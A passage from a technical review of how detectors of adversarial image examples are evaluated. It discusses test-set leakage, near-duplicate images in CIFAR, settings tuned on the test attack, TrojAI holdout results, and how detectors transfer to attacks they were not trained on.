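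In the paper's printed algorithm, each adversarial image is compared with the clean batch that was attacked to make it, which includes the image's own original. A detector in use would not have that original. The paper does say that a new input should be compared with clean training images, but it also describes computing the test features with the printed steps. The leak was probably minor, since the noisy copies were also compared with a batch that included their originals and, in the plotted example, the estimates separated adversarial from clean images only in the late layers.

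### Near-duplicates in the standard datasets

A grouped split assumes that different files show different photographs. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, checked this assumption for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a small network on the training images and used its features to find the nearest training image for each test image. They then inspected the pairs by eye, closest first, until 20 pairs in a row were clearly different.

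| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Further duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Share of the 10,000 test images | 3.25% | 10% |
| ResNet-110 error on the whole test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| ResNet-110 error on images with a duplicate in training | 0% | 2.9% |

Most of these pairs are the same photograph with different cropping, colour or scale. CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates, so a search for identical files would have found no overlap between its training and test sets. The counts depend on how similar two images must be to be called duplicates. Barz and Denzler note that Recht and colleagues had put the share for CIFAR-10 at 8%.

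The ciFAIR datasets replace the duplicates with new images. Across six architectures, the average error rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, but their ranking hardly changed.

The damage is probably even smaller for a detector. Suppose its true accuracy is 90% and it correctly labels every test image that has a duplicate in the training set because it has memorised the duplicate. Its measured accuracy would be 0.0286 × 100% + 0.9714 × 90%, or 90.3%, on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on CIFAR-100. Even these figures overstate the effect, because the training set usually contains both a clean and an adversarial version of the duplicate, so recognising the photograph is not enough to determine the label. Near-duplicates could change the ranking of two detectors that differ by half a percentage point, but they cannot explain why a detector scores 90% rather than 60%.

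The problem can get worse when the base classifier or the detector also trains on a large outside collection. CIFAR's images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, and *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes an automatic filter for researchers who train on that collection. The filter removes every image within a fixed pixel distance of a CIFAR test image, then applies two measures of visual similarity to the more distant candidates. It removed 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 of CIFAR-100 test images. Under an earlier definition, nearly 14 million images would have counted as near-duplicates.

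Even a large number of duplicates can have little effect on results. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports on image classifiers pre-trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. Fewer than 50,000 of those were duplicates or near-duplicates of images in the test sets, and removing the affected images from the test sets barely changed the results. Using ciFAIR, or keeping known duplicates in one group, is still worthwhile because it takes very little effort.

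### Images the base classifier has already seen

A detector that reads activations depends on two sets of training images, its own and the base classifier's. Suppose its clean examples come from the classifier's training set and its adversarial examples from attacks on the classifier's test set. The detector can then separate clean from adversarial examples according to whether the classifier was trained on the original image. If the detector's test data are drawn the same way, this cue also works on them, even though the detector was not trained on those images.

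The cue can be very direct in Feinman and colleagues' density score. If the input is one of the training images of the predicted class, the sum includes a term for the input itself, which equals 1, while a photograph from the test set has no such term. When σ is small, few other images are close enough to add much to the sum, so this term can make up most of the total.

Other features also carry the cue, though less directly. One sign of this is the ResNet-110 that made no errors on duplicated CIFAR-10 images. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) provides another, with a statistical test of whether a classifier is independent of a given set of images. The test compares the classifier's ordinary error rate on the set with a second figure. To get the second figure, they search for small shifts of each correctly classified image that make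 the classifier err, and count the resulting mistakes with weights that correct for the search. Both figures estimate the same true error rate if the classifier is independent of the images, but if it has fitted them, the ordinary figure is too low and the two differ.

For every ImageNet classifier examined, the test rejected independence from the training images with a confidence close to 1. That result applies to whole sets of images. A detector would have to recognise single images, which is harder, though it also receives the activations as well as the predicted labels.

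Metzen and colleagues avoided the worst version of this leak. The classifier had trained on all of the detector's training photographs and none of its test photographs, so whether it had trained on a photograph did not indicate whether an image was clean or adversarial. This difference between the detector's training and test sets is more likely to lower its test score than to raise it.

It is cleaner to take all of the detector's labelled examples from images that the classifier has not trained on. Ma and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both did this by splitting the classifier's test set, but this leaves little data. Ma and colleagues also discarded every image the classifier misclassified. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 84.56%, which leaves about 6,800 photographs for training the detector and 1,700 for testing it. With 1,700 independent items, Hoeffding's margin for an error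 rate is 3.3 percentage points.

Discarding those images makes the test easier as well as smaller. Clean photographs that confuse the classifier could plausibly cause false alarms, and they would make up about 15% of clean inputs in use, but the false-positive rate on the filtered set excludes them.

### Settings chosen on the test attack

A detector's designers must choose settings such as the layer it reads, the number of neighbours and the threshold. If they choose them by trying the attack that they will later test on, they have used information about the test even when every test photograph is new. These choices affect the results. Metzen and colleagues found that the best layer for detecting FGSM was not the best one for DeepFool.

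Lee and colleagues give a good measurement of how much. They picked 10% of the classifier's test images at random to fit the logistic regression and all other settings, using cross-validation within that 10%, and evaluated on the remaining 90%. One of those settings is the size of a small change that they make to every input before scoring it. They did this once with the attack that they would test on and once with FGSM only. These are the ROC-AUC values for the Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet:

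| Dataset | Test attack | Fitted on the test attack | Fitted on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 0.958 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| CIFAR-100 | C&W | 0.918 | 0.910 |
| SVHN | DeepFool | 0.957 | 0.722 |
| SVHN | C&W | 0.922 | 0.867 |

The losses range from almost nothing to 0.235. On another architecture, DenseNet, the CIFAR-10 score for DeepFool did not change (0.834 both times). All of these scores come from photographs that were not used to fit the detector, and the trained part of the detector is only a logistic regression with one weight per layer. A detector with few parameters can evidently still depend on the attack used to set them.

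Fitting on the test attack is legitimate if the claim is only about that attack, and Lee and colleagues label the two columns as known and unknown attacks. But an attack is not fully unseen if it was used to choose the detector's settings. Ma and colleagues chose k, the number of neighbours, by the ROC-AUC averaged across five attacks. They then trained the detector on one of the five, a single-step gradient attack, and tested it on the other four as previously unseen. The regression was not trained on those four, but they had already influenced the choice of k.

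This leak looks small. They chose k, a single whole number, on training photographs, and their curves show that the score varies little with it. The kernel-density detector they used for comparison is more sensitive to its bandwidth, which they chose in the same way. They also scaled the features of each test attack "to fit the training data", which could be a larger concern. This is harmless if they reused the scale of the training data, but if they computed a new scale from each batch of test images, the detector relied on information from a whole batch of the new attack.

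To keep the sets from sharing information in this way, designers need to split attacks as well as photographs, using some for training, others for choosing settings, and the rest for a single final test. They can choose the detector's threshold without using any attacks, because clean validation images are enough to set a false-positive rate.

### One test set and many tries

Designers can also learn about a test set from the scores alone. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues explained this danger in *The Reusable Holdout* (*Science*, 2015).

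Scores can quickly become misleading once they guide the next version. Suppose 100 "detectors" answer by coin flip on a test set of 1,000 items, half of them adversarial. If we reverse the answers of every detector that scores below 50%, the average score rises to about 51.3%. If all 100 then vote on each item, the majority is right on about 60% of the test items but only 50% of new ones. This gap of about 10 points exceeds the corrected Hoeffding margin of 6.4 points for 100 versions fixed in advance, even though the vote was built using only the 100 scores.

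As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues proposed putting a program between the analyst and the holdout data. If a model's score on the holdout set is close to its score on the training set, the program returns only the training score. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added. This allows many more queries of the holdout set before its scores become unreliable, but Werpachowski and colleagues point out that it works only if everyone follows a strict protocol, which nobody can enforce for a public benchmark.

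So far, the evidence from practice is reassuring. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell for every model, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, and the gains carried over in full. If the progress had come from years of tuning to the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images.

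In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Entrants see their score on one part of the test data each time they submit, and the organisers rank them on another part at the end. The two scores mostly agreed. Werpachowski and colleagues applied their independence test to two ImageNet architectures, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and could not reject independence from the test set at any reasonable confidence level. A failure to reject is weaker evidence than a rejection, but the same test readily detected dependence on the training images.

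It is unclear how far this applies to detectors. The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, and the coin-flip trick with 100 tries would raise the score there from 50% to only 51.4%. Detector test sets are often far smaller. Metzen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, for example, used 500 photographs. Detectors also have no common benchmark with hidden labels, so researchers generate their own test data and can run their detectors on it as often as they like without anyone else knowing.

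The bigger difference is that designers of detectors reuse attacks. For about a decade, they have tested their ideas on FGSM, the iterative methods, DeepFool and C&W, and have presumably kept the ideas that worked, which is adaptive reuse of a sample of about four attacks. Recht and colleagues could check for over-fitting by collecting new photographs with the old procedure, but nobody can draw a fresh sample of attacks that way, because no sampling procedure produced the original attacks.

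### What TrojAI found

TrojAI offers some of the best direct evidence on over-fitting in learned detectors, though its detectors classify whole models rather than inputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, and Reese and colleagues describe three sets of models per round. Teams received the training set and could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours for scoring on a test set that NIST kept hidden on its own machines. NIST also hid a holdout set, which it used to check whether teams had used their repeated scores to fit their detectors to the test set.

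The score was cross-entropy, for which lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time gives ln 2, about 0.693, and to beat the first round a detector had to get below half of that, 0.3465. Five submissions from four teams did so on the test set. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives their scores on the holdout set:

| Team | Cross-entropy on holdout | ROC-AUC on holdout |
|---|---|---|
| IceTorch | 0.225 | 0.971 |
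| IceTorch, later submission | 0.233 | 0.969 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | 0.920 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | 0.895 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | 0.895 |

NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively over-fitted the test set. That is reasonable for the top three, but the last two no longer met the threshold on the holdout set. Some decline is normal when submissions are selected because they passed, since a detector that passed partly by luck on 100 models will probably not be as lucky on the next 100. The holdout scores have 95% margins of about 0.12, which are too wide to show whether the decline came from luck or over-fitting.

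A code repository posted by the user jiachengyu lists Perspecta's Round 1 cross-entropy as 0.30 on the test set and 0.281 on the hidden holdout set, which is slightly better. In Round 2, a successor team scored 0.32 on the test set and 0.38 on the holdout set. Each set had 144 models in that round, so the 0.06 gap could also be chance.

For the final report, Reese and colleagues ran the detectors submitted to Round 4 on the round's 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. Many detectors did better on the training set than on the two hidden sets, which is over-fitting in the narrow sense. Three consecutive submissions from the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team scored very well on the training set and poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training set but well enough on the hidden sets to beat the round. Test scores were not significantly better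 than holdout scores, so the teams do not seem to have extracted information through repeated submissions.

This lack of test-set over-fitting is only moderately encouraging for detectors of adversarial inputs, because TrojAI hid its test models and limited the number of submissions. Researchers who test on data they generated themselves have neither safeguard.

To look for over-specialisation, Reese and colleagues ran detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4, all on image classifiers, on the models of the other two rounds:

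| Team | Built for | On its own round | On the other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 2 | good | slight success on 3, poor on 4 |
| ARM-UCSD | Round 3 | good | poor on 2 and 4 |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 3 | good | several submissions good on 2, none on 4 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 4 | good | poor on 2 and 3 |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 4 | good | some submissions good on 2 and fair on 3 |

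Over-specialisation was thus much more severe than over-fitting to the test set. NIST warns on its results page that the leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

Reese and colleagues take the broader success of some later submissions as a sign that detectors were becoming more general, but familiarity with the earlier rounds could also explain it. By Round 4 the teams had already worked on the models of Rounds 2 and 3, so good scores on earlier rounds don't show how the detectors perform on unfamiliar data. Only the runs on later rounds test that, and the best results on those runs were slight.

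## Over-fitting to the attacks and attack strengths used in training

Most TrojAI detectors did badly on rounds other than their own. The equivalent check for a detector of adversarial inputs is the unseen-attack test, in which researchers train the detector on one attack and test it on another.

### How an unseen-attack test works

Researchers divide the source photographs into a training part and a test part. They attack the training part with attack A, train the detector on the result and fix its threshold. Then they attack the test part with attack B, keeping the same base classifier. New photographs are still necessary, because a detector that had memorised its clean training images would otherwise get the clean half of the test right from memory.

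Repeating this for every pair of attacks fills a matrix. Metzen and colleagues did so for five attacks on their ten ImageNet classes. Each number is the detector's accuracy on balanced data, so 0.5 is chance:

| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative, ℓ∞ | Iterative, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative, ℓ∞ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
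| Iterative, ℓ2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The same-attack scores, on the diagonal, average 0.88. The other twenty cells average 0.78, and the lowest two are 0.61. This gap is far too wide to be due to chance, since even Hoeffding's conservative bound gives a margin of only about 6 points for 500 test photographs.

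A low score off the diagonal can mean that the detector has over-specialised, or that attack B is hard for any detector. To separate the two, let S(A, B) be the score of a detector trained on A and tested on B, and compute the transfer loss:

L(A, B) = S(B, B) − S(A, B)

A detector's loss on an attack is how far it scores below the detector trained on that attack. The detector trained on FGSM scores 0.61 on the ℓ2 version of DeepFool, and the detector trained on that version scores 0.85, a loss of 0.24. The largest loss is 0.26, which occurs when the detector trained on the ℓ2 iterative attack is tested on FGSM or on the ℓ∞ iterative attack. The two iterative attacks follow nearly the same procedure and differ mainly in how they measure the size of the perturbation.

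The mean of a row is a fair summary if the attacker picks an attack without considering the detector. If the attacker can try several attacks and use the one that works best, the row's lowest score matters instead. By that measure, DeepFool is the best attack to train on here, because both DeepFool rows have a minimum of 0.81 and the other three rows have minimums of 0.66 or less.

Nobody can make this choice without first seeing how each detector does on the test attacks, and it does not seem to carry over to other data. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Detectors trained on DeepFool did not generalise well to the other attacks, while those trained on the iterative attacks did relatively well on DeepFool.

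### Weak and strong versions of one attack

An attack's strength can matter as much as its type. In 2017, Zhitao Gong, Wenlu Wang and Wei-Shinn Ku trained a separate network to tell clean images from adversarial ones (*Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*). The network missed perturbations weaker than those in its training data. Metzen and colleagues found the same asymmetry on both of their datasets. Detectors trained on a small ε worked reasonably well on a large one, but those trained on a large ε mostly did not work well on a small one.

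Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, found an extreme case of over-fitting to attack strength. They measured how much an attack changes the activations at each layer of the base classifier, and used this to decide where to attach a small detector. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet, they trained one detector on each of five versions of PGD, three weak (ε = 0.125) and two strong (ε = 8). The detectors trained on weak versions had an ROC-AUC of at least 0.996 on all five. The detectors trained on strong versions scored 1.000 on strong attacks but between 0.500 and 0.632 on weak ones.

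A simple model explains most of this asymmetry. Suppose the detector gives each image a score for how abnormal its activations look. Clean images have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attack of strength s moves the mean to s and leaves the spread alone. With balanced training data, the best threshold is halfway between the means, at s/2. The results for attacks of strength 2 and 6 are:

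| Trained on | Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate, strength 2 | Detection rate, strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 6 | 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 99.9% |
| Strength 2 | 1 | 16% | 84% | nearly 100% |

Training on the strong attack puts the threshold too high for the weak one. A detector trained on the weak attack catches both, which is why Sterneck and colleagues encourage researchers to consider it. But in this model, training on the weak attack raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 16%, and at the low base rates discussed earlier, almost every alarm would be false. Their detectors avoided this problem because they separated even the weak attacks from clean images almost perfectly.

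The strong attacks in that experiment were probably too destructive to be a realistic test. When Sterneck and colleagues made perturbations with ε = 8 on a different network and gave the images to the ResNet, it put them all in the same class. Recognising such images is not much of an achievement, so the perfect scores in that part of the matrix deserve little weight.

The model has only one score, which ranks attacked images above clean ones whatever the training attack was. But the detectors with an ROC-AUC of 0.500 on weak attacks ranked those images no better than chance, so they must have learned a different score. They may have relied on a cue that only very large perturbations produce.

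### When the ranking transfers and the threshold does not

In the model, both detectors have a ROC-AUC of 0.92 on the attack of strength 2, although one catches 16% of those images and the other 84%. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a change that keeps the order, such as halving every score, leaves it the same but can make a fixed threshold useless.

Sterneck and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a detector on FGSM and tested it on their weakest PGD attack. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.999, but its accuracy on balanced data was 0.504 with the usual threshold of 0.5. It gave nearly every image a very low probability of being adversarial. About 99% of the clean images scored between 0.000001 and 0.001, and over 99% of the attacked ones scored above 0.001. At 0.5, the detector must have caught fewer than 2% of the attacked images. A threshold of 0.001 would have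 given an accuracy above 99%.

They found that threshold by inspecting the scores on the new attack, which a defender could not do in advance. But if about 99% of clean images score below 0.001, a defender could get about the same threshold without running PGD, by setting it for a 1% false-positive rate on clean validation images. The failure came from treating the detector's output as a real probability, when it was calibrated, at best, for the mixture of clean and FGSM images in training.

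Setting the threshold on clean images does not always fix the problem so completely. In the model above, a threshold of 1.645 gives a 5% false-positive rate and catches 64% of the strength-2 attacks. That is much better than 16%, but about one attack in three still gets through, because the scores of clean and attacked images overlap and no threshold can change that.

Reporting only ROC-AUC on unseen attacks can therefore make a detector look usable when it would miss nearly all adversarial examples at its stated threshold, while reporting only accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 can make a good detector look worthless. The detection rate at a threshold set on clean validation images avoids both problems and is closer to what a defender could achieve.

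### A detector that fell from 99.8% to 51.4%

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) measured transfer loss in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*. They tested three detectors, first trained on the same attack used in the test and then trained only on FGM, their name for FGSM.

Their own detector treats a residual network as moving an input through space step by step. Block m moves the input from position x_m to x_{m+1} = x_m + r_m(x_m). For each block, the detector records the squared length of the step r_m, divided by its number of dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between the step and a vector of ones. A random forest then uses these numbers to classify the input as clean or adversarial. An adversarial example starts close to clean images of one class and ends among images of another, so at some block its step should differ from those of the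 images it started near.

The second detector is the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. The third computes natural scene statistics, regularities in the pixel values of ordinary photographs, and makes no use of the base classifier. Karkar and colleagues split the classifier's test images 90/10 before attacking them, so no test photograph had a version in the training set. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet, averaged over five runs. In each cell, the first number comes from training on the test attack and the second from training on FGM only:

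| Test attack | Transport | Mahalanobis | Natural scene statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 94.1% → 89.3% | 82.1% → 77.3% | 94.3% → 92.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 97.5% → 96.0% | 86.8% → 77.2% | 95.0% → 93.9% |
| AutoAttack | 88.9% → 85.1% | 80.5% → 72.1% | 88.8% → 51.8% |
| DeepFool | 100.0% → 91.0% | 91.5% → 80.1% | 99.8% → 51.4% |
| C&W | 98.0% → 93.2% | 85.6% → 79.9% | 93.9% → 50.8% |
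| HopSkipJump | 99.9% → 93.0% | 85.5% → 79.7% | 99.7% → 52.1% |
| Boundary attack | 96.6% → 90.9% | 80.2% → 79.3% | 92.1% → 59.9% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. HopSkipJump and the boundary attack use only the classifier's predictions.

Testing a detector on the attack used to train it may reveal little about how well it detects other attacks. The detector based on scene statistics beat the Mahalanobis detector on every attack when both had trained on the test attack. But after training on FGM alone, it scored close to chance on AutoAttack, DeepFool, C&W and HopSkipJump, and only slightly better on the boundary attack. It trailed the Mahalanobis detector by 19 to 29 points on those five attacks. Neither detector had trained on any of the test photographs.

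The scene-statistics detector lost about two points or less on the attacks in the first two rows, APGD and the basic iterative method, which both repeat the FGSM step. A test on only these two unseen attacks would have given accuracies of 92.1% and 93.9%, and the claim that the detector generalises to unseen attacks would have been true of every attack tested.

The transport detector held up far better, which is evidence that learned detectors do not always depend on the training attack. It still lost up to 9 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNeXt network, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 78.2% on C&W and from 84.9% to 73.3% on AutoAttack. Over-specialisation explains only part of the low AutoAttack score, since the detector trained on AutoAttack did not do very well either.

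### A larger matrix with some reversed scores

The largest matrices are in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). Its detector converts the activations from each of five layers of the base classifier into a vector of the same length, and treats the five vectors as the words of a sentence. A TextCNN, an existing small convolutional network designed to classify text as positive or negative, then classifies the image as adversarial or not. The idea is that a perturbation is barely visible in the early layers and grows as it passes through the network, so the sequence should contain more information than any one layer.

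They used seven attacks, four of them at two settings each, which makes eleven versions. They trained a separate detector on each version and tested it on all eleven, for three datasets and two base classifiers:

| Base classifier and dataset | Mean ROC-AUC of each detector (lowest to highest) | Worst single cell |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 0.939 to 0.993 | 0.698 |
| ResNet-34, SVHN | 0.931 to 0.987 | 0.773 |
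| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 0.856 to 0.970 | 0.348 |
| Inception-V3, CIFAR-10 | 0.903 to 0.990 | 0.673 |
| Inception-V3, SVHN | 0.905 to 0.982 | 0.709 |
| Inception-V3, CIFAR-100 | 0.693 to 0.898 | 0.267 |

A detector trained on DeepFool had a mean score above 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with either classifier. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, its lowest score on any version was 0.961.

The means somewhat overstate how well the detectors handle other attacks, because each mean includes the attack that the detector was trained on, often at two strengths. This makes almost no difference when every score is near 1, but it matters more for the weakest detector, which was trained on FGSM with the Inception network on CIFAR-100. Its mean falls from 0.693 to 0.628 without the two FGSM versions.

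Wang and colleagues mention that the detector trained on EAD, a relative of C&W, scored below 0.5 on AutoAttack. Their tables contain eleven scores below 0.5, all on CIFAR-100 with AutoAttack as the test attack. These came from detectors trained on FGSM, JSMA (which changes a few influential pixels), DeepFool, C&W or EAD. DeepFool was the best training attack on the other two datasets, but on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet, the detector trained on it scored 0.348 and 0.397 on the two versions of AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues instead single out PGD as the attack whose detector generalises well, and they recommend combining detectors trained on DeepFool and PGD.

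An ROC-AUC below 0.5 is worse than chance. At 0.267, the detector rates a randomly chosen clean image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen AutoAttack image 73% of the time. A defender who knew this could reverse the detector's output and get an ROC-AUC of 0.733, so the activations did contain useful information, but the detector had learned to use it in the wrong direction.

One possible explanation is that detectors trained on DeepFool, C&W and EAD might learn to flag images near the boundary between two classes, because these attacks look for small perturbations and tend to leave an image there. AutoAttack can push an image well past the boundary, where it would look more typical of its new class than a real photograph does. This would also explain why the reversals occur on CIFAR-100, where the classifiers are right only about three-quarters of the time and many clean images presumably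 lie near a boundary. It does not explain why detectors trained on FGSM and JSMA were also reversed, so there must be at least one other cause.

Reversals can occur even in a detector trained without any attacks. Wang and colleagues also tested PNDetector, which is trained only on photographs and their negatives. With the ResNet on CIFAR-10, its ROC-AUC was 0.978 on C&W but 0.338 on the stronger version of AutoAttack.

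### Are the unseen attacks really different?

An attack left out of training may use a new method or be a close variant of an attack used in training. FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD all change the input using the sign of the gradient, within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, while DeepFool, C&W and EAD search for a perturbation just large enough to change the label. AutoAttack combines four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD.

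In Wang and colleagues' matrices, this grouping evidently matters a great deal on CIFAR-100 but very little on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset. One group is FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, and the other is DeepFool, C&W and EAD. For CIFAR-100 with the Inception network, the average ROC-AUC is 0.92 when the training and test attacks are different members of the same group, and 0.71 when they come from different groups. For CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, the averages are 0.98 and 0.96.

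The grouping is also only a rough guide. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, the detector trained on C&W scored 1.000 on FGSM, which is in the other group, but 0.817 on EAD, which is in the same group as C&W. The same attack can be hard to detect in one study and easy in another. Wang and colleagues describe DeepFool as one of the hardest attacks to detect, while for Karkar and colleagues' transport detector it was the easiest when the detector was trained on it. Both teams generated DeepFool with the same software library, so the difference must come from the settings, the base classifiers or the detectors.

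The best way to tell whether two attacks are alike for a given detector is therefore to look at the matrix. If training on either one gives a good score on the other, they count as roughly one attack in the earlier bound on the share of attacks a detector might miss.

### Strong results from 2025

The most impressive recent matrix is in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The detector is built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP's image and text encoders stay frozen. The only trained parts are an adapter that adjusts the image features and a set of vectors that replace words in the text prompt, which together have 0.59 million parameters. The detector classifies an image by whether its features are closer to those of the prompt for "clean" or the prompt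 for "adversarial".

They hoped that a model with such broad training would already have a compact representation of natural images, so that any perturbation would stand out. To test this, they attacked photographs of celebrities' faces with eight methods, trained a detector on each method and tested every detector on all eight. Most of the 64 accuracies were above 98%. The detector trained on FGSM, the simplest attack, scored at least 99.5% on five of the other seven attacks and 98.4% on a sixth. On the seventh, TIPIM, which other researchers had developed to protect faces from recognition software, it scored 94.5%, the lowest of the 64 accuracies.

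The same cell has a macro-F1 of 84.4%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, and macro-F1 averages it over the clean and adversarial classes.) The gap between this and the 94.5% accuracy comes mostly from the composition of the test set. The reported pairs of accuracy and macro-F1 are consistent with about 7% of the test images being clean. In that case, a detector that called everything adversarial would be right 93% of the time, so 94.5% is not as good as it sounds. But if every test set used the same clean images, the detector's near-perfect score on FGSM means that it flagged fewer than 1% of them. Nearly all its errors on TIPIM must then be missed attacks, and missing about 6% of the attacks is a good result for the worst cell of a matrix.

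Attack strength seems a more likely explanation for the weakness than the difference between physical and digital perturbations that Zhang and colleagues propose. In their second matrix, made with a different perturbation size, the FGSM detector scored 99.7% on TIPIM, and the lowest accuracy in the matrix was 98.2%. If TIPIM differed in kind from the other attacks, changing the perturbation size should not have removed the weakness.

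These results seriously challenge the idea that a detector trained on one attack will fail on others, but they have two limits. First, all eight attacks are gradient-based, and most are variations on FGSM that add repetition, a random start, momentum, random resizing or smoothing of the gradient. The matrix includes nothing like C&W or DeepFool, which revealed the scene-statistics detector's weakness, and no attack that uses only the classifier's outputs. Second, the paper does not state whether the test faces differ from the training faces.

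*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a more varied set of attacks: FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Its detector computes 51 numbers from the image, without using the base classifier. Nine describe how the image's energy is spread over fine and coarse detail, 39 describe the size and direction of local changes in brightness, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images. A small standard classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

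Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.75% when the training and test attacks were the same, and between 86.17% and 99.6% when they differed. Some accuracy is lost in transfer, but even the worst result is far above chance. This is surprising after the collapse of the scene-statistics detector, which also relied on simple properties of the image. Because the two experiments used different features and different attacks, we cannot tell which difference matters. Together they show that detectors with hand-designed image features can transfer to new attacks, but do not always do so.

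### Three protocols that people call generalisation

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of their detector on all eight attacks and tested it on new examples of the same eight. It scored between 99.8% and 99.9% on each, and they present this too as evidence that their method generalises. The result shows that one detector can handle eight attacks at once, which is useful in practice, but it doesn't show how well the detector would do on an attack it hadn't trained on.

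*NeuroTrace* (2026), a recent paper on a learned detector, is more careful about this and declines to call training on all the attacks "attack-agnostic". The distinction is worth keeping, because three different protocols lead to claims that sound alike:

| Training attacks | Test attacks | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | The same ones | One detector can cover several known attacks |
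| One | All the others | A cue learned from one attack also works on the others |
| All but one family | The family left out | Experience with many kinds of attack helps with a new kind |

The matrices above use the second protocol. It is a harsh test, because a real defender would be unlikely to train on a single attack when free software implements dozens. The third protocol is closer to a real defender's position, but it works only if researchers hold out a whole family of attacks. If they train on PGD and the basic iterative method and hold out FGSM, they have in effect trained on the test attack. They also need to finalize every setting before they run the held-out family, to avoid leakage.

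## Over-fitting to traces left by how the data were made

An unseen-attack test changes the attack but often keeps the software that prepares the images. Suppose a team loads its clean photographs straight from disk, while its attack program saves the adversarial images in another file format. A detector can then separate the two classes by the traces of the format. New photographs prepared in the same two ways carry the same traces, and so do images from a new attack run in the same program. The detector could therefore get a perfect score on both new photographs and a new attack without having learned anything about adversarial examples.

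A cue of this kind is a shortcut, meaning that it separates the classes in one dataset but isn't part of what makes an input adversarial. Shortcuts work even when the training and test sets share no paired or duplicate photographs, because the same people prepared both sets in the same way.

### Border pixels in handwritten digits

A well-documented shortcut comes from MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had proposed detecting adversarial images with principal component analysis (PCA), which converts an image's 784 pixel values into 784 components, each a weighted sum of the pixels. The components are ordered by how much the training images vary along them, from most to least. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the late components are larger in magnitude for adversarial images than for clean ones.

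Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the analysis with their own attack. For each component j they computed its average size over N images:

S(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ |PCA(Xᵢ)ⱼ|

Clean and adversarial digits had the same averages on the first components but very different averages on the late ones, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported.

MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly zero. Because these pixels barely vary, PCA leaves them to the last components. The last 74 components, 9.4% of the total, account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. The attack can change any pixel, and a typical adversarial digit has slightly positive values along the border, which show up in those components.

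A rule that flags any digit with a non-zero border pixel would presumably work about as well as the PCA. It would also pass a test on thousands of new digits, because their borders are black too. On CIFAR-10, where the photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

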